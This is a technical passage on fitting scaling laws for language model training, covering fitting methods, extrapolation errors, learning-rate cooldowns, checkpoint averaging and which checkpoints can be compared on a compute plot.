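Approach 3 has a reputation for being unstable, and Czech and colleagues show why. For one artificial dataset, they measured how sharply the fitting error curves as the five constants change. The curvature was about 350 billion times as large in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The flattest directions were those of A and B. An optimizer can stop far from the minimum along such flat directions because each further step barely reduces the error.

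Their solution is variable projection. If α and β are fixed, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are just known numbers for each run, and the formula becomes

L = E + A·(known number) + B·(known number)

Linear regression finds the best E, A and B for this equation exactly, without a search. The algorithm tries a 32 by 32 grid of α and β values, solves for E, A and B at each of the 1,024 pairs, and then refines the best pair with an optimizer. A grid over all five constants with the same number of points would have only four values per constant. In the example above, the steepest curvature of the remaining two-dimensional problem was only 11 times the flattest.

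Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 noisy artificial datasets with unequal exponents and drifting grids. The largest error in the exponent for the best model size was 716% for Approach 2 and 296% for Approach 3 fitted from a single random start. It was 44% for Approach 3 with log-sum-exp terms and a grid of starts, and 34% for variable projection. Typical errors were similar for the last two methods, so Approach 3 also works when fitted carefully.

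The tested version of variable projection minimizes squared errors, so it lacks the Huber loss's protection against outliers. Outliers were removed before most of the fits to real runs. The simulations also assume that the additive formula is true. If it isn't, a better optimizer can improve the fit but can't correct the formula.

### Testing a fit on larger runs

Researchers often report a formula's fit as R², the share of the variation in the losses that the formula explains. R² is a weak test because losses vary so much between small and large runs that almost any sensible decreasing curve scores close to 1.

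*Skaling* reports fits of the additive formula to two large grids of training runs, Farseer, a public dataset of 404 runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters, and Meta's own set of 134 runs. The formula had an R² of 0.995 on Farseer and 0.992 on Meta's grid. For held-out runs inside the fitted range, its average absolute relative error was about 0.8% on both. For runs beyond that range in both model size and amount of data, the error rose to 2.5% on Farseer and 5.2% on Meta's grid. At a loss of 2, an error of 5.2% is 0.10, twice the difference in loss that the original Chinchilla formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

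Held-out runs therefore have to be larger than the fitted ones. Runs held out at random are mostly close to fitted runs, and formulas that agree within the fitted range can diverge outside it. But large runs are scarce, so the errors above come from only seven runs for Farseer and three for Meta.

Residual plots help because they show the residual, the gap between measured and predicted loss, for every run. If the formula has the right shape, the residuals scatter around zero with no pattern. The residuals from the rounded Chinchilla constants were visibly not centered on zero. A pattern that depends on N and D suggests that the formula itself has the wrong shape, and may show where its extrapolations will fail.

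### When size and data interact

*Skaling*, a paper from Meta, found such a pattern by plotting the additive formula's errors on a grid of model size against tokens. The errors were small in the middle but reached several percent in the corners, positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two. One would expect this saddle shape if model size and data interact.

In the additive formula, doubling the model size lowers the loss by the same amount however much data the model trains on. The researchers estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly from neighboring runs, without assuming a formula, and found that extra parameters helped more when there was more data. Their Skaling law allows for this with one extra exponent, k:

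L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the additive formula when k = 1, but model size and data reinforce each other when k is below 1. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two grids.

The Skaling law generally reduced extrapolation errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On Farseer, the error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% for larger models and from 1.98% to 0.88% for larger amounts of data. For runs with both larger models and more data, it fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's grid but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer. The law also worked well when the researchers fitted it only to small models with varying amounts of data and short runs with varying model sizes, which used about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on Meta's grid.

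Raising the sum of the penalties to a power doesn't change which model size minimizes it, so the allocation formula still holds. But the fitted constants differ, which changes the recommended allocation. On Farseer, extrapolating to 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives about 380 tokens per parameter with the additive formula and between 20 and 40 with the Skaling law. Estimates from the measured slopes also fall between 20 and 40.

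The evidence for the new formula is weaker on other data. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, k was 0.77 and the new formula was about as accurate as the additive one. On Farseer, the fitted E fell from 0.45 to 0.03, which can't be a realistic estimate of how unpredictable text is. A small k and a large E both make the curve flatten, and none of the runs was large enough to separate the two effects.

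Some of the additive formula's errors may also come from how researchers fit it. The Meta researchers fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, so that E cancels out, and then estimated E. This cut the additive formula's error on the largest Farseer runs from 2.5% to 0.8%, which was lower than the Skaling law's error with either method. On the largest runs in Meta's grid, the additive formula's error was still 3.7%.

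### Untrained and overfitted models

The additive formula also breaks down for very short runs, which matters when including early checkpoints in a fit. As the number of training tokens approaches zero, the formula's loss goes to infinity, but an untrained model does no worse than guessing evenly among the tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is a loss of 10.4. For a billion-parameter model, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss above 10.4 when there are fewer than about 4 million training tokens.

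Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, make this criticism and add two more. In the additive formula, a larger model always has a lower loss, whereas a real model that is too large for its data can overfit, meaning that it memorizes the training examples and does worse on new text. The formula's D also counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. Bryant and Liu propose

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

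L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It follows from the vocabulary size, so it doesn't need to be fitted. T is the total number of tokens processed, and D now counts only the unique ones. The first two terms of h are the familiar penalties for a finite model and finite training. The third penalizes overfitting, and it grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique data increases. As h grows, h/(1 + h) approaches 1, so the loss can't rise above L₀.

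When h is small and the data is plentiful, the formula is nearly the same as the additive one. With E at 1.82 and L₀ at 10.4, h is about 0.02 at a loss of 2, and the cap lowers the reducible loss by 2%. At a loss of 3.5, h is about 0.24 and the cap lowers it by 20%, so the cap mostly changes the fit for small runs. It also makes size and training reinforce each other, as a k below 1 does in the Skaling law.

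Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine datasets, including Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. They held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the highest-compute runs from Hoffmann and colleagues, its typical error was about 0.8%, versus 2.3% for the additive formula. The comparison did not include the Skaling law.

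More flexible formulas don't always extrapolate better. The paper that introduced the Farseer dataset proposed a formula with nine constants. *Skaling* found it less accurate than the additive formula in six of eight tests when fitted to the full grids, but more accurate in all eight when both formulas were fitted only to the low-compute edges. In Bryant and Liu's fits, its error on the highest-compute Farseer runs was a third of the additive formula's. The two studies held out different runs and used different optimizers, and a formula with that many constants is hard to fit.

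Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. It can include other inputs, such as the learning rate, and can represent a loss that falls and then rises. They choose the number of bends by testing each option on runs outside the range used to fit it. On held-out runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the formula's error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the additive formula. It also extrapolated best on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. But in simulations without noise, it could predict the loss beyond a bend only if some of the fitted runs were close to that bend.

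## Why an unfinished run differs from a shorter finished one

The formulas so far depend only on N and D, so they predict the same loss for a finished run and for a longer, unfinished run at the same token count. The measured losses differ because only the finished run has been through its cooldown, the last part of the schedule, when the learning rate falls towards zero and the loss drops quickly. Researchers can account for this either by changing training so that one long run yields finished models at several token counts, or by adding the learning rate to the formula.

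### Noise in the parameters

Each update varies slightly with the batch of text used to compute it, so it is a useful step plus a random error. These errors make the parameters jitter around the point of lowest loss without settling there, and a higher learning rate makes the jitter wider.

A model with a single parameter w shows how the jitter depends on the learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½hw² above its minimum, where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises on either side. An update with learning rate η moves w a fraction ηh of the way to the minimum and adds a random error with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the batch's estimate of the slope. The variance v of the parameter stops changing when

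v = (1 − ηh)²·v + η²σ²

For small ηh, this gives v = ησ²/(2h). The average extra loss is ½hv = ησ²/4, which is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth eventually removes nine-tenths of the extra loss.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term for a bowl-shaped loss with many parameters. Each direction in parameter space adds to the loss a quarter of the learning rate times the noise variance in that direction.

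A low learning rate from the start would avoid the noise but make learning too slow. Each step covers only a fraction ηh of the remaining distance, so progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and h is therefore small, requires a high rate. Schedules therefore start high and end low. The drop can't be instantaneous, because the parameters need more steps to move from where the noise left them to the minimum.

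Real language models behave much like this picture. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) measured the loss along the straight line in parameter space between a checkpoint from before a cooldown and one from after it. The loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second, so the cooldown apparently moved the model down into a valley it was already above.

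### The cosine mismatch

A cosine schedule for a language model typically ends at 10% of its peak learning rate. Halfway through, the rate is 55% of the peak, and three-quarters of the way through it is 23%. In the one-parameter model, a checkpoint from the halfway point would therefore have 5.5 times as much extra loss from noise as a run whose schedule ended there.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested cosine schedules of different lengths in 2022 and found that a model reached the lowest loss for a given number of training tokens only when the schedule ended at that number. Hägele and colleagues repeated the test on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web text, code, papers and other sources, and got the same result at every training length they checked.

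Because of this mismatch, scaling studies that use cosine schedules need a separate run for each training length, which takes a lot of compute. Cosine runs are also hard to extend. By the end of the schedule, the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes a loss spike from which the model recovers slowly.

Extrapolating a cosine loss curve is also misleading, because part of the fall near the end comes from the declining learning rate and stops when the schedule does. If a power law in D is fitted to checkpoints from the whole run, the losses in the middle are too high and those at the end are about right, so the fit overstates how much data helps. Luo and colleagues point out that a law for final losses is biased at intermediate steps because those models have had too little learning rate decay.

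### Branching cooldowns from one run

Hägele and colleagues' remedy is an older schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Other papers call it trapezoidal, after its shape, or warmup-stable-decay (WSD). Up to the start of the cooldown, nothing in the schedule depends on when training will end. A team can therefore get finished models of several lengths from a single long run:

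1. Train one model of each size at a constant learning rate after warmup, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. To get a finished model at D tokens, go back to the checkpoint at 0.8D and train a copy on the remaining 0.2D tokens while the learning rate falls to zero.
3. Place the result on the compute axis at 6ND, as if it had been a separate run.
4. Continue the main run from its latest checkpoint at the constant rate, without using the cooled copy.

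Separate runs at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter would process 70 tokens per parameter in total. If cooldowns over the last 10% of training branch from one main run instead, the main run only has to reach 22.5 tokens per parameter and the four cooldowns add 7, for a total of 29.5, or 42% as much. Hägele and colleagues made this calculation for the model sizes in the Chinchilla study and estimated that total compute would have fallen from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP.

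They had to assume those four lengths, which lie close together. Hoffmann and colleagues' schedules for a single model size differed in length by up to a factor of 16. If four lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over that range, the longest run uses most of the total compute, so branching saves only about a third of the total.

The method is useful only if the branched models are as good as separately trained ones. Hägele and colleagues tested this with eight model sizes from 33 to 360 million parameters, each trained for three lengths between roughly 10 and 30 tokens per parameter. They trained every combination of size and length from scratch with a cosine schedule, and also branched three cooldowns from one constant-learning-rate run per size. The two methods gave almost the same loss for every combination, and branching took about half the compute. Smaller experiments on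 another dataset, OpenWebText2, gave similar results.

The two schedules also matched for a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Its average score over eight benchmarks was 46.26 with the cosine schedule and 46.20 with a constant learning rate and a linear cooldown. At eight billion parameters, limited resources allowed only a short comparison on 12 billion tokens, in which the losses again matched.

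Constant and cosine schedules need different peak learning rates. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, the best constant rate was about half the best peak for cosine, which is plausible because a constant-rate run spends much longer at its peak. Researchers who switch schedules but keep the old peak could mistake the effect of a badly tuned learning rate for an effect of the schedule.

### The length and shape of the cooldown

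A longer cooldown removes more noise but leaves fewer steps for the phase when the model learns fastest. In a 124-million-parameter model, the final loss fell below that of the cosine run when the cooldown took up 10% to 20% of the steps. The benefit levelled off at around 20%, and cooldowns that took up most of the run were worse.

The necessary share shrinks as runs get longer. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown over the last 10,000 steps almost matched cosine. That is only 5% of the run. What seems to matter is that the cooldown has enough steps in absolute terms. (This run went through its 6-billion-token dataset more than three times, but so did the cosine run.)

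Hägele and colleagues also compared several cooldown shapes. If x is the fraction of the cooldown completed, a linear cooldown multiplies the peak learning rate by 1 − x. The best shape they found multiplies it by 1 − √x, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Halfway through the cooldown, the linear version is at 50% of the peak and the square-root version is at 29%. The square-root version consistently gave a lower loss, and the gap grew with the length of training.

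Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, dispute that this order holds for all cooldown lengths. In runs of 50,000 steps, they found that 1 − √x beat a cosine-shaped cooldown when the cooldown took up 10% of the run but lost to it at 50%. The two results are compatible, because Hägele and colleagues tested shapes only at 10% and 20% and warned that the order might change at very different lengths. The 1 − √x cooldown lowers the learning rate so early that a lot of learning is lost when the cooldown lasts half the run.

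Two finished runs can also have slightly different losses because one ended at a higher learning rate. Hägele and colleagues' main cosine runs ended at 10% of the peak rate. When they let the cosine schedule fall to zero or nearly zero, its loss improved enough to match that of the square-root cooldown. The billion-parameter model's average benchmark score, however, fell from 46.26 to 45.88 when the cosine schedule ended at zero.

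### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints from the same run can also reduce noise, without extra training or any change to the main run. If the checkpoints' random errors were independent, the average of four would have a quarter of the variance of one. But neighboring checkpoints share some of their noise, which limits the gain, and averaging over a long stretch includes earlier checkpoints that had learned less.

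Hägele and colleagues averaged the parameters over windows of 500 steps, then combined these averages to test longer windows. The best windows covered at most 2,500 steps. In runs with a constant learning rate, averaging lowered the loss a lot, but not as much as a cooldown did. They also tried an optimizer designed to work without a learning-rate schedule. It did well when its momentum settings were right, but the cooldown matched or beat it in every comparison.

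Averaging also works on cosine runs. The losses of averaged models from the middle of a long cosine schedule largely overlapped with the best losses from shorter, finished schedules. This could help researchers who have only the checkpoints from someone else's cosine run, provided the checkpoints are close enough together.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, averaged checkpoints in a scaling study of continued training on long texts after training on short ones. They measured perplexity on tokens that a reference model could predict well only by using distant parts of the text. For a model with 245 million non-embedding parameters, they compared 25 combinations of short-text and long-text training. Raw checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate had higher and noisier perplexity than runs with a linear learning-rate decay,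 but the average of the last four checkpoints closely matched the decayed runs.

They then fitted a scaling law to averaged checkpoints from four smaller models. They used it to predict a run with 821 million non-embedding parameters on about 100 billion long-text tokens, over eight times the largest long-text budget in the fit. The average error in log perplexity was 0.66%.

Qiao and colleagues found a closer match between averaging and decay than Hägele and colleagues did, possibly because of the learning rate. Qiao's group held the rate constant at the final value from the short-text stage, a tenth of that stage's peak. Much of the noise had gone before the experiment began, so averaging had less to remove. Their result doesn't show that averaging four checkpoints would be enough in a run still at its peak rate.

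### A formula for the loss at every step

The other approach is to leave the runs as they are and predict how the learning rate affects the loss. Tissue and colleagues propose this formula for a model of fixed size after s steps:

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

L₀, A, C and α are fitted constants. C is not the training compute here, and L₀ is the loss floor for a run at a constant learning rate, not the loss of an untrained model. S₁ and S₂ are two areas calculated from the schedule.

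S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far. It roughly measures how far the parameters have moved. At a constant learning rate, S₁ is proportional to the number of steps, so the first two terms are an ordinary power law in the amount of data.

S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen and how long ago. Tissue and colleagues noticed that the loss responds with a delay. When they lowered the learning rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned. They model the delay with a running total m that fades by a factor λ at each step:

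m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, so the term in parentheses is the latest drop in the learning rate. S₂ is the sum of m over all steps. With λ = 0.999, the value they used, a drop adds to S₂ for thousands of steps and eventually contributes 1,000 times its size. If the learning rate rises, m falls and the predicted loss goes up.

They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule ending at zero. The model had 594 million non-embedding parameters, and the peak rate was 0.0002. The result was

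L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

For 60,000 steps at the constant rate, S₁ is 60,000 × 0.0002 = 12. The power-law term is then 0.109. S₂ is zero because the rate never falls, so the predicted loss is 2.737.

A cosine schedule that falls to zero over 60,000 steps has half the area of the constant schedule, so S₁ is 6 and the power-law term rises to 0.160. But the learning rate has fallen by 0.0002, which makes S₂ almost 0.2 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.082. The prediction is 2.706, 0.031 lower than at the constant rate.

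The table gives the formula's predictions for these two schedules and two others, all with the same peak rate.

| Schedule | Loss at 20,000 steps | Loss at 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 2.828 | 2.737 |
| Cosine, finished | 2.840 | 2.706 |
| Constant rate, linear cooldown over last 20% | 2.778 | 2.669 |
| Cosine twice as long, at its halfway point | 2.814 | 2.710 |

The cooldown gives the lowest loss at both lengths because it keeps most of the area under the learning-rate curve and still gets most of the benefit of lowering the rate. Its lead over cosine is larger than in Hägele and colleagues' experiments, but they tuned the peak rate separately for each schedule.

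At 20,000 steps, the finished cosine run has the highest loss of the four, higher even than the unfinished run of twice the length, so the mismatch is reversed. The learning rate in this setup was so low that, after 20,000 steps, the model still gained more from moving further than from reducing noise. Tissue and colleagues also found in their measurements that a constant rate sometimes ended with a lower loss than cosine in short runs. At 60,000 steps the unfinished run is slightly worse, and at 100,000 the loss given by the formula is 0.013 higher for the unfinished run than for the finished one.

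The size of the mismatch depends on the training setup, so no fixed correction works for every run. Hägele and colleagues used learning rates around 0.001 and batches of about 0.1 million tokens, compared with 0.0002 and 4 million in this fit. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both add noise, which probably explains why finishing the schedule mattered more in their runs.

The formula predicted the loss of 60,000-step runs with an average error of about 0.2%, or about 0.005 at a loss of 2.7. These runs used schedules that it had not been fitted to, including one whose learning rate repeatedly fell and rose. To cover several model sizes, Tissue and colleagues add a term B/N^β. They also multiply the S₂ term by a power of N, because they found that larger models gain more from a cooldown.

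### The multi-power law

Tissue and colleagues' formula assumes that the benefit of a drop in the learning rate approaches its full value exponentially. With λ = 0.999, about 95% of it arrives within 3,000 steps. Luo and colleagues tested this with runs that had a single sudden drop. One trained for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then continued at 0.00009. They compared its loss with that of a constant-rate run at points where both had the same sum of learning rates. The gap grew to about 0.09, but it kept growing slowly for much longer than an exponential curve would allow, and a power law fitted better.

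Their multi-power law treats every small drop in a schedule in this way and adds up the benefits:

L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G_k(t)

S₁ is again the sum of the learning rates, counted from the end of warmup, and S_W is the sum during warmup. The last term adds up the drops at all steps k up to the current step t. Each drop eventually lowers the loss by B times its size, and G_k is the share of that benefit received so far:

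G_k(t) = 1 − (1 + C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k)^(−β)

S_k is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t. It is close to zero just after the drop, so G_k is too. G_k then approaches 1 along a power law. The formula has seven fitted constants: L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ.

Luo and colleagues fitted the constants separately for models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. Each fit used three loss curves:

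- a constant rate for 24,000 steps
- a cosine schedule of 24,000 steps
- a 16,000-step run whose rate dropped once, to 30% of its first value

They then predicted constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps, two 24,000-step runs with a constant rate followed by a linear or exponential decay, and two runs with a single drop to 10% or 60%. None of the fitted runs had a long constant phase followed by a gradual cooldown, so the law had to predict that shape from its parts.

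| Model size | Average error, Tissue and colleagues' formula | Average error, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Both formulas are accurate enough for most purposes. Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.001, and both formulas have errors larger than that.

A harder test is to use the law to design a schedule. Luo and colleagues searched for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, among schedules where the rate never rises. They found a long constant phase followed by a decay to nearly zero, although they had not fitted the law to any runs of this kind. Models trained with this schedule had final losses more than 0.02 lower than cosine runs, and also did better than tuned versions of the usual constant-then-decay schedules. The same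 search with Tissue and colleagues' formula provably leads to a degenerate schedule, so that formula's errors matter more for design than for prediction.

The law's constants apply only to one combination of model size, batch size and peak learning rate, so every model size on a compute plot needs its own fit. The law is somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates, and very long runs deviate slightly from its predictions. Its derivation also assumes that every batch contains new text, so a run that repeats data could depart from the predicted curve for reasons unrelated to the schedule.

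### Functional scaling laws

Tissue et al. and Luo et al. found their formulas mostly by looking at loss curves. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen et al. (2025) start from a simpler learning problem and prove how its loss depends on the whole schedule. The scaling law is "functional" because its input is a function, the learning rate over time, instead of a single number such as D.

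The law measures progress in intrinsic time, the sum of the learning rates so far, which is the same quantity as S₁. Two steps at a rate of 0.001 count as much as one at 0.002. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, give its simplest form, for a model of unlimited size:

reducible loss after k steps ≈ e(t_k) + Σ K(t_k − t_j)·η_j²

The sum covers all earlier steps j, and t_k is the intrinsic time at step k. The first term, e, is the signal-learning term. It is the error that would remain if the updates had no noise, and it falls as a power of intrinsic time. In the second term, step j adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, η_j². The forgetting kernel, K, is the share of that noise still present after a further t_k − t_j of intrinsic time. K also falls as a power law, because noise decays quickly in directions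 where the loss is steep and slowly where it is flat.

A high learning rate therefore adds more noise at each step, but it also makes intrinsic time pass faster, so the model learns more and old noise fades sooner. During a cooldown, little new noise comes in, while enough intrinsic time passes for the old noise to fade. If the rate dropped straight to zero, intrinsic time would stop and the old noise would remain.

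At a constant learning rate η with batch size B, the law has three terms: one that depends on model size, one that falls as the run gets longer, and a noise term proportional to η/B that does not shrink with more training. A constant-rate run therefore levels off above the loss that a cooldown would reach, and an estimate of the irreducible loss E fitted to its checkpoints includes the noise term. In Tissue and colleagues' fit, the corresponding difference in the loss floor is about 0.08.

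The learning rate schedule can even change the exponent. Li, Chen and colleagues work out how fast the reducible loss falls with the amount of data D when every run uses the best learning rate for its length. In their simulated example, it falls as D^(−1/3) with a constant learning rate and as D^(−1/2) with a long constant phase followed by a decay. With 100 times as much data, the first schedule cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 4.6 and the second by a factor of 10. Without decaying the learning rate, Porian and colleagues recovered the usual exponent for the best model size, but that exponent describes how to divide compute between model size and data, not how fast the loss falls.

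The proofs rest on assumptions that language models don't meet:

- The model is a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. A neural network also learns its features.
- The loss is the squared error, and the training labels are the true values plus random noise from a normal distribution.
- The strength of the features and their contribution to the target both fall as power laws, and the features have no extreme outliers.
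- Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate and sees each example only once. Language models normally use Adam-type optimizers, which rescale each parameter's updates.

The 2025 proofs also replace the separate training steps with a continuous process. The "≈" in the formula means only that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other, so the theorems give rates of improvement, not actual losses.

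Applying the law to language models requires fitting its constants, which Li, Chen and colleagues did for models with 400 million and one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. They fitted the law to a run whose learning rate dropped in two steps, at 80% and 90% of training, and the fitted law predicted the loss curves of a cosine run and a run with a constant rate and cooldown. They also show that the law can be rearranged into nearly the same form as the multi-power law, which gives that formula some theoretical support.

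Li, Wang and colleagues used the law to work out when the learning rate should start to fall. In their model, the best schedule for easy tasks decays from the beginning. Signal learning is slow on hard tasks, so the best schedule for them stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and decays only at the end. The decay's share of the run shrinks towards zero as training gets longer, which fits Hägele and colleagues' result that 5% was almost enough in their long run.

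### Which checkpoints can share a plot

The experiments and formulas suggest that, as a practical rule, two checkpoints belong on the same plot of loss against compute if they are at the same stage of comparable schedules. For a compute frontier, this normally means using only finished models. A model with a cooldown branched from a longer run counts as finished, and its compute is that of the training before the branch plus the cooldown.

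The schedules should also end the same way. A run whose learning rate ends at 10% of its peak and one whose rate goes to zero differ slightly in loss, even when both are complete. Peak learning rates and batch sizes can vary with model size, but they should suit each size.

Checkpoints from constant-learning-rate runs can be plotted together once warmup is over. The plot can give the right model sizes, as it did for Porian and colleagues, but its exponent for loss may be wrong. Adding finished models would create a false drop in loss. In the 60,000-step example, the cooled model's loss is 0.068 lower than that of the constant-rate model with the same N and D.

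Averaged checkpoints fall between unfinished and finished runs. They can stand in for finished models if a few real cooldowns, at both small and large model sizes, show that the remaining gap is small.

Checkpoints from the middle of cosine schedules are the hardest to use, because their learning rates depend on how long each run was meant to last. Two such checkpoints with the same N and D can have different losses just because one team planned a longer run. If the full schedule is known, researchers can include these checkpoints in a fit whose formula includes the learning rate. They can also compare checkpoints at the same fraction of their schedules, as studies of normalized training curves do. Otherwise, only the last checkpoint of each run belongs on the plot.

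## Whether intermediate checkpoints improve the fit

The learning-rate schedule makes an unfinished run's loss differ from that of a shorter finished run. Intermediate checkpoints can still improve a fit if the extra points help more than this mismatch hurts. Researchers have tested this by fitting the same formula with and without the checkpoints.

### Fits to published models

Choshen and colleagues ran the broadest test. They collected 485 models from more than 40 families, including the open model suites Pythia, OPT and OLMo, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to different parts of the collection. Every law had the additive form used by Hoffmann and colleagues.

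For each family, they held out the largest model size and fitted the five constants to the smaller models by least squares. They then predicted the largest model's losses and averaged the absolute relative error, which is the gap between predicted and measured loss, divided by the measured loss.

Fitting to whole training curves worked much better than fitting only to the end of training. The best errors were typically around 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one. It was less clear how much of each curve to keep, but using only the last part was rarely the best choice.

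Including checkpoints from the very start of training often made the fit worse. For some families, such as OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% with all checkpoints and between 4% and 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens. Dropping fewer early checkpoints gave noisier results, and dropping more made little difference. Early training has more loss spikes, and the learning rate is still warming up for part of it, which the formula doesn't account for.

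Hoffmann and colleagues recommend training on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a model with 500 million parameters reaches at 10 billion tokens. Smaller models reach it sooner, so discarding checkpoints before 10 billion tokens removes all of their checkpoints up to that ratio. This does little harm when the goal is to predict a large model's loss late in training, but it removes the points that show which model size is best for a small compute budget.

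Choshen and colleagues also predicted a model's final loss from its own earlier checkpoints. The size penalty is then constant, so the fit only extrapolates over tokens. This generally worked from about a third of the way through the run. However, training a model for 30% of its run takes about twice as much compute as training a model a seventh of the size for the full number of tokens. In the OLMo family, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%, using constants for model size from another study. The same approach failed for OPT, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 25% when made from the 13-billion-parameter model and by 15% when made from the 30-billion-parameter one.

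### Which checkpoints counted as targets

Choshen and colleagues' formula defines their targets as every checkpoint of the largest model after 30% of its training tokens, though they describe the targets as a few checkpoints near the end of training. A checkpoint a third of the way through training therefore counts as much as the final model.

This definition favors fits to whole training curves, because most of the targets are intermediate checkpoints. On a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak, the learning rate is still 81% of the peak at the 30% mark. Checkpoints from the middle of smaller runs similarly come from before the learning rate has finished decaying, so including them could improve the score on this test while making predictions for finished models worse.

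The range of token counts matters too. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the last 10% of each run covers only 270 to 300 billion, while the targets go down to 90 billion. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the data penalty changes by just 4% over the fitted range but by 55% over the range of the targets. The end of training therefore provides almost no information about the data exponent β, and a fit to it has to extrapolate to much smaller token counts. Fitting whole curves would predict the targets better even if the losses along those curves were slightly wrong. The test does not show that checkpoints are as good as separate finished runs of several lengths, which take more compute.

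An average error of 4% is also too large to show the effect of the schedule. At a loss of 2.7, it is 0.11, which is more than the 0.068 by which the cooldown lowered the loss in the 60,000-step example above. Choshen and colleagues consider 4% about the best anyone should expect, partly because published reruns of the same model with different random seeds had differed by up to 3.5%. Others have measured far less seed noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008, and Luo and colleagues found differences of about 0.001. Seed noise that small cannot explain errors of several percent, so most of the error probably comes from the formula, the schedules or a few outlier runs.

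### Refits with and without checkpoints

In their survey of scaling papers, Li and colleagues tested checkpoints on two smaller and more uniform sets of runs. They trained the first set themselves, using cosine schedules and models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The second set came from Porian and colleagues and used models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Li and colleagues fitted the additive formula to each set five times: with final checkpoints only, with all checkpoints, and with all checkpoints except those from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run.

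In both sets, all four fits with intermediate checkpoints were closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' published law than the fit to only final checkpoints. These fits also often changed less when Li and colleagues varied other choices, such as the starting guesses for the constants. But Li and colleagues call the effect "unreliable" because it depended on those choices.

A fit's closeness to Hoffmann and colleagues' law is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the published constants came from an optimizer that had stopped too early. A better test is to predict the loss of larger models that have finished training, as Choshen and colleagues partly did. A stable fit can also be biased if the mid-run losses are all too high in a similar way.

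Other researchers can rarely check how much a published law depends on such choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fit a quantitative scaling law, but many omit details needed to repeat the fit.

| Information | Papers without it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training setup | 11 |
| Definition of the variables in the equation | 15 |
| Description of the evaluation | 22 |
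| Description of the curve fitting | 23 |
| Analysis code | 32 |
| Measured scores or model checkpoints | 34 |

Many papers also don't report how many data points each fit uses. In those that do, the number ranges from four to several hundred and is usually below 50.

### How the selection changes the recommended model

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of 22 models for testing such choices. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. The researchers trained each on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, saving a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens. They also branched off copies every 10 billion tokens over the first 100 billion and cooled down the copies' learning rates, and they trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the original learning rate.

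They then estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute, using a frontier (Approach 1) and one formula fitted to all the losses (Approach 3).

| Checkpoints in the fit | Exponent from the frontier | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All, at constant learning rate | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
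| After cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

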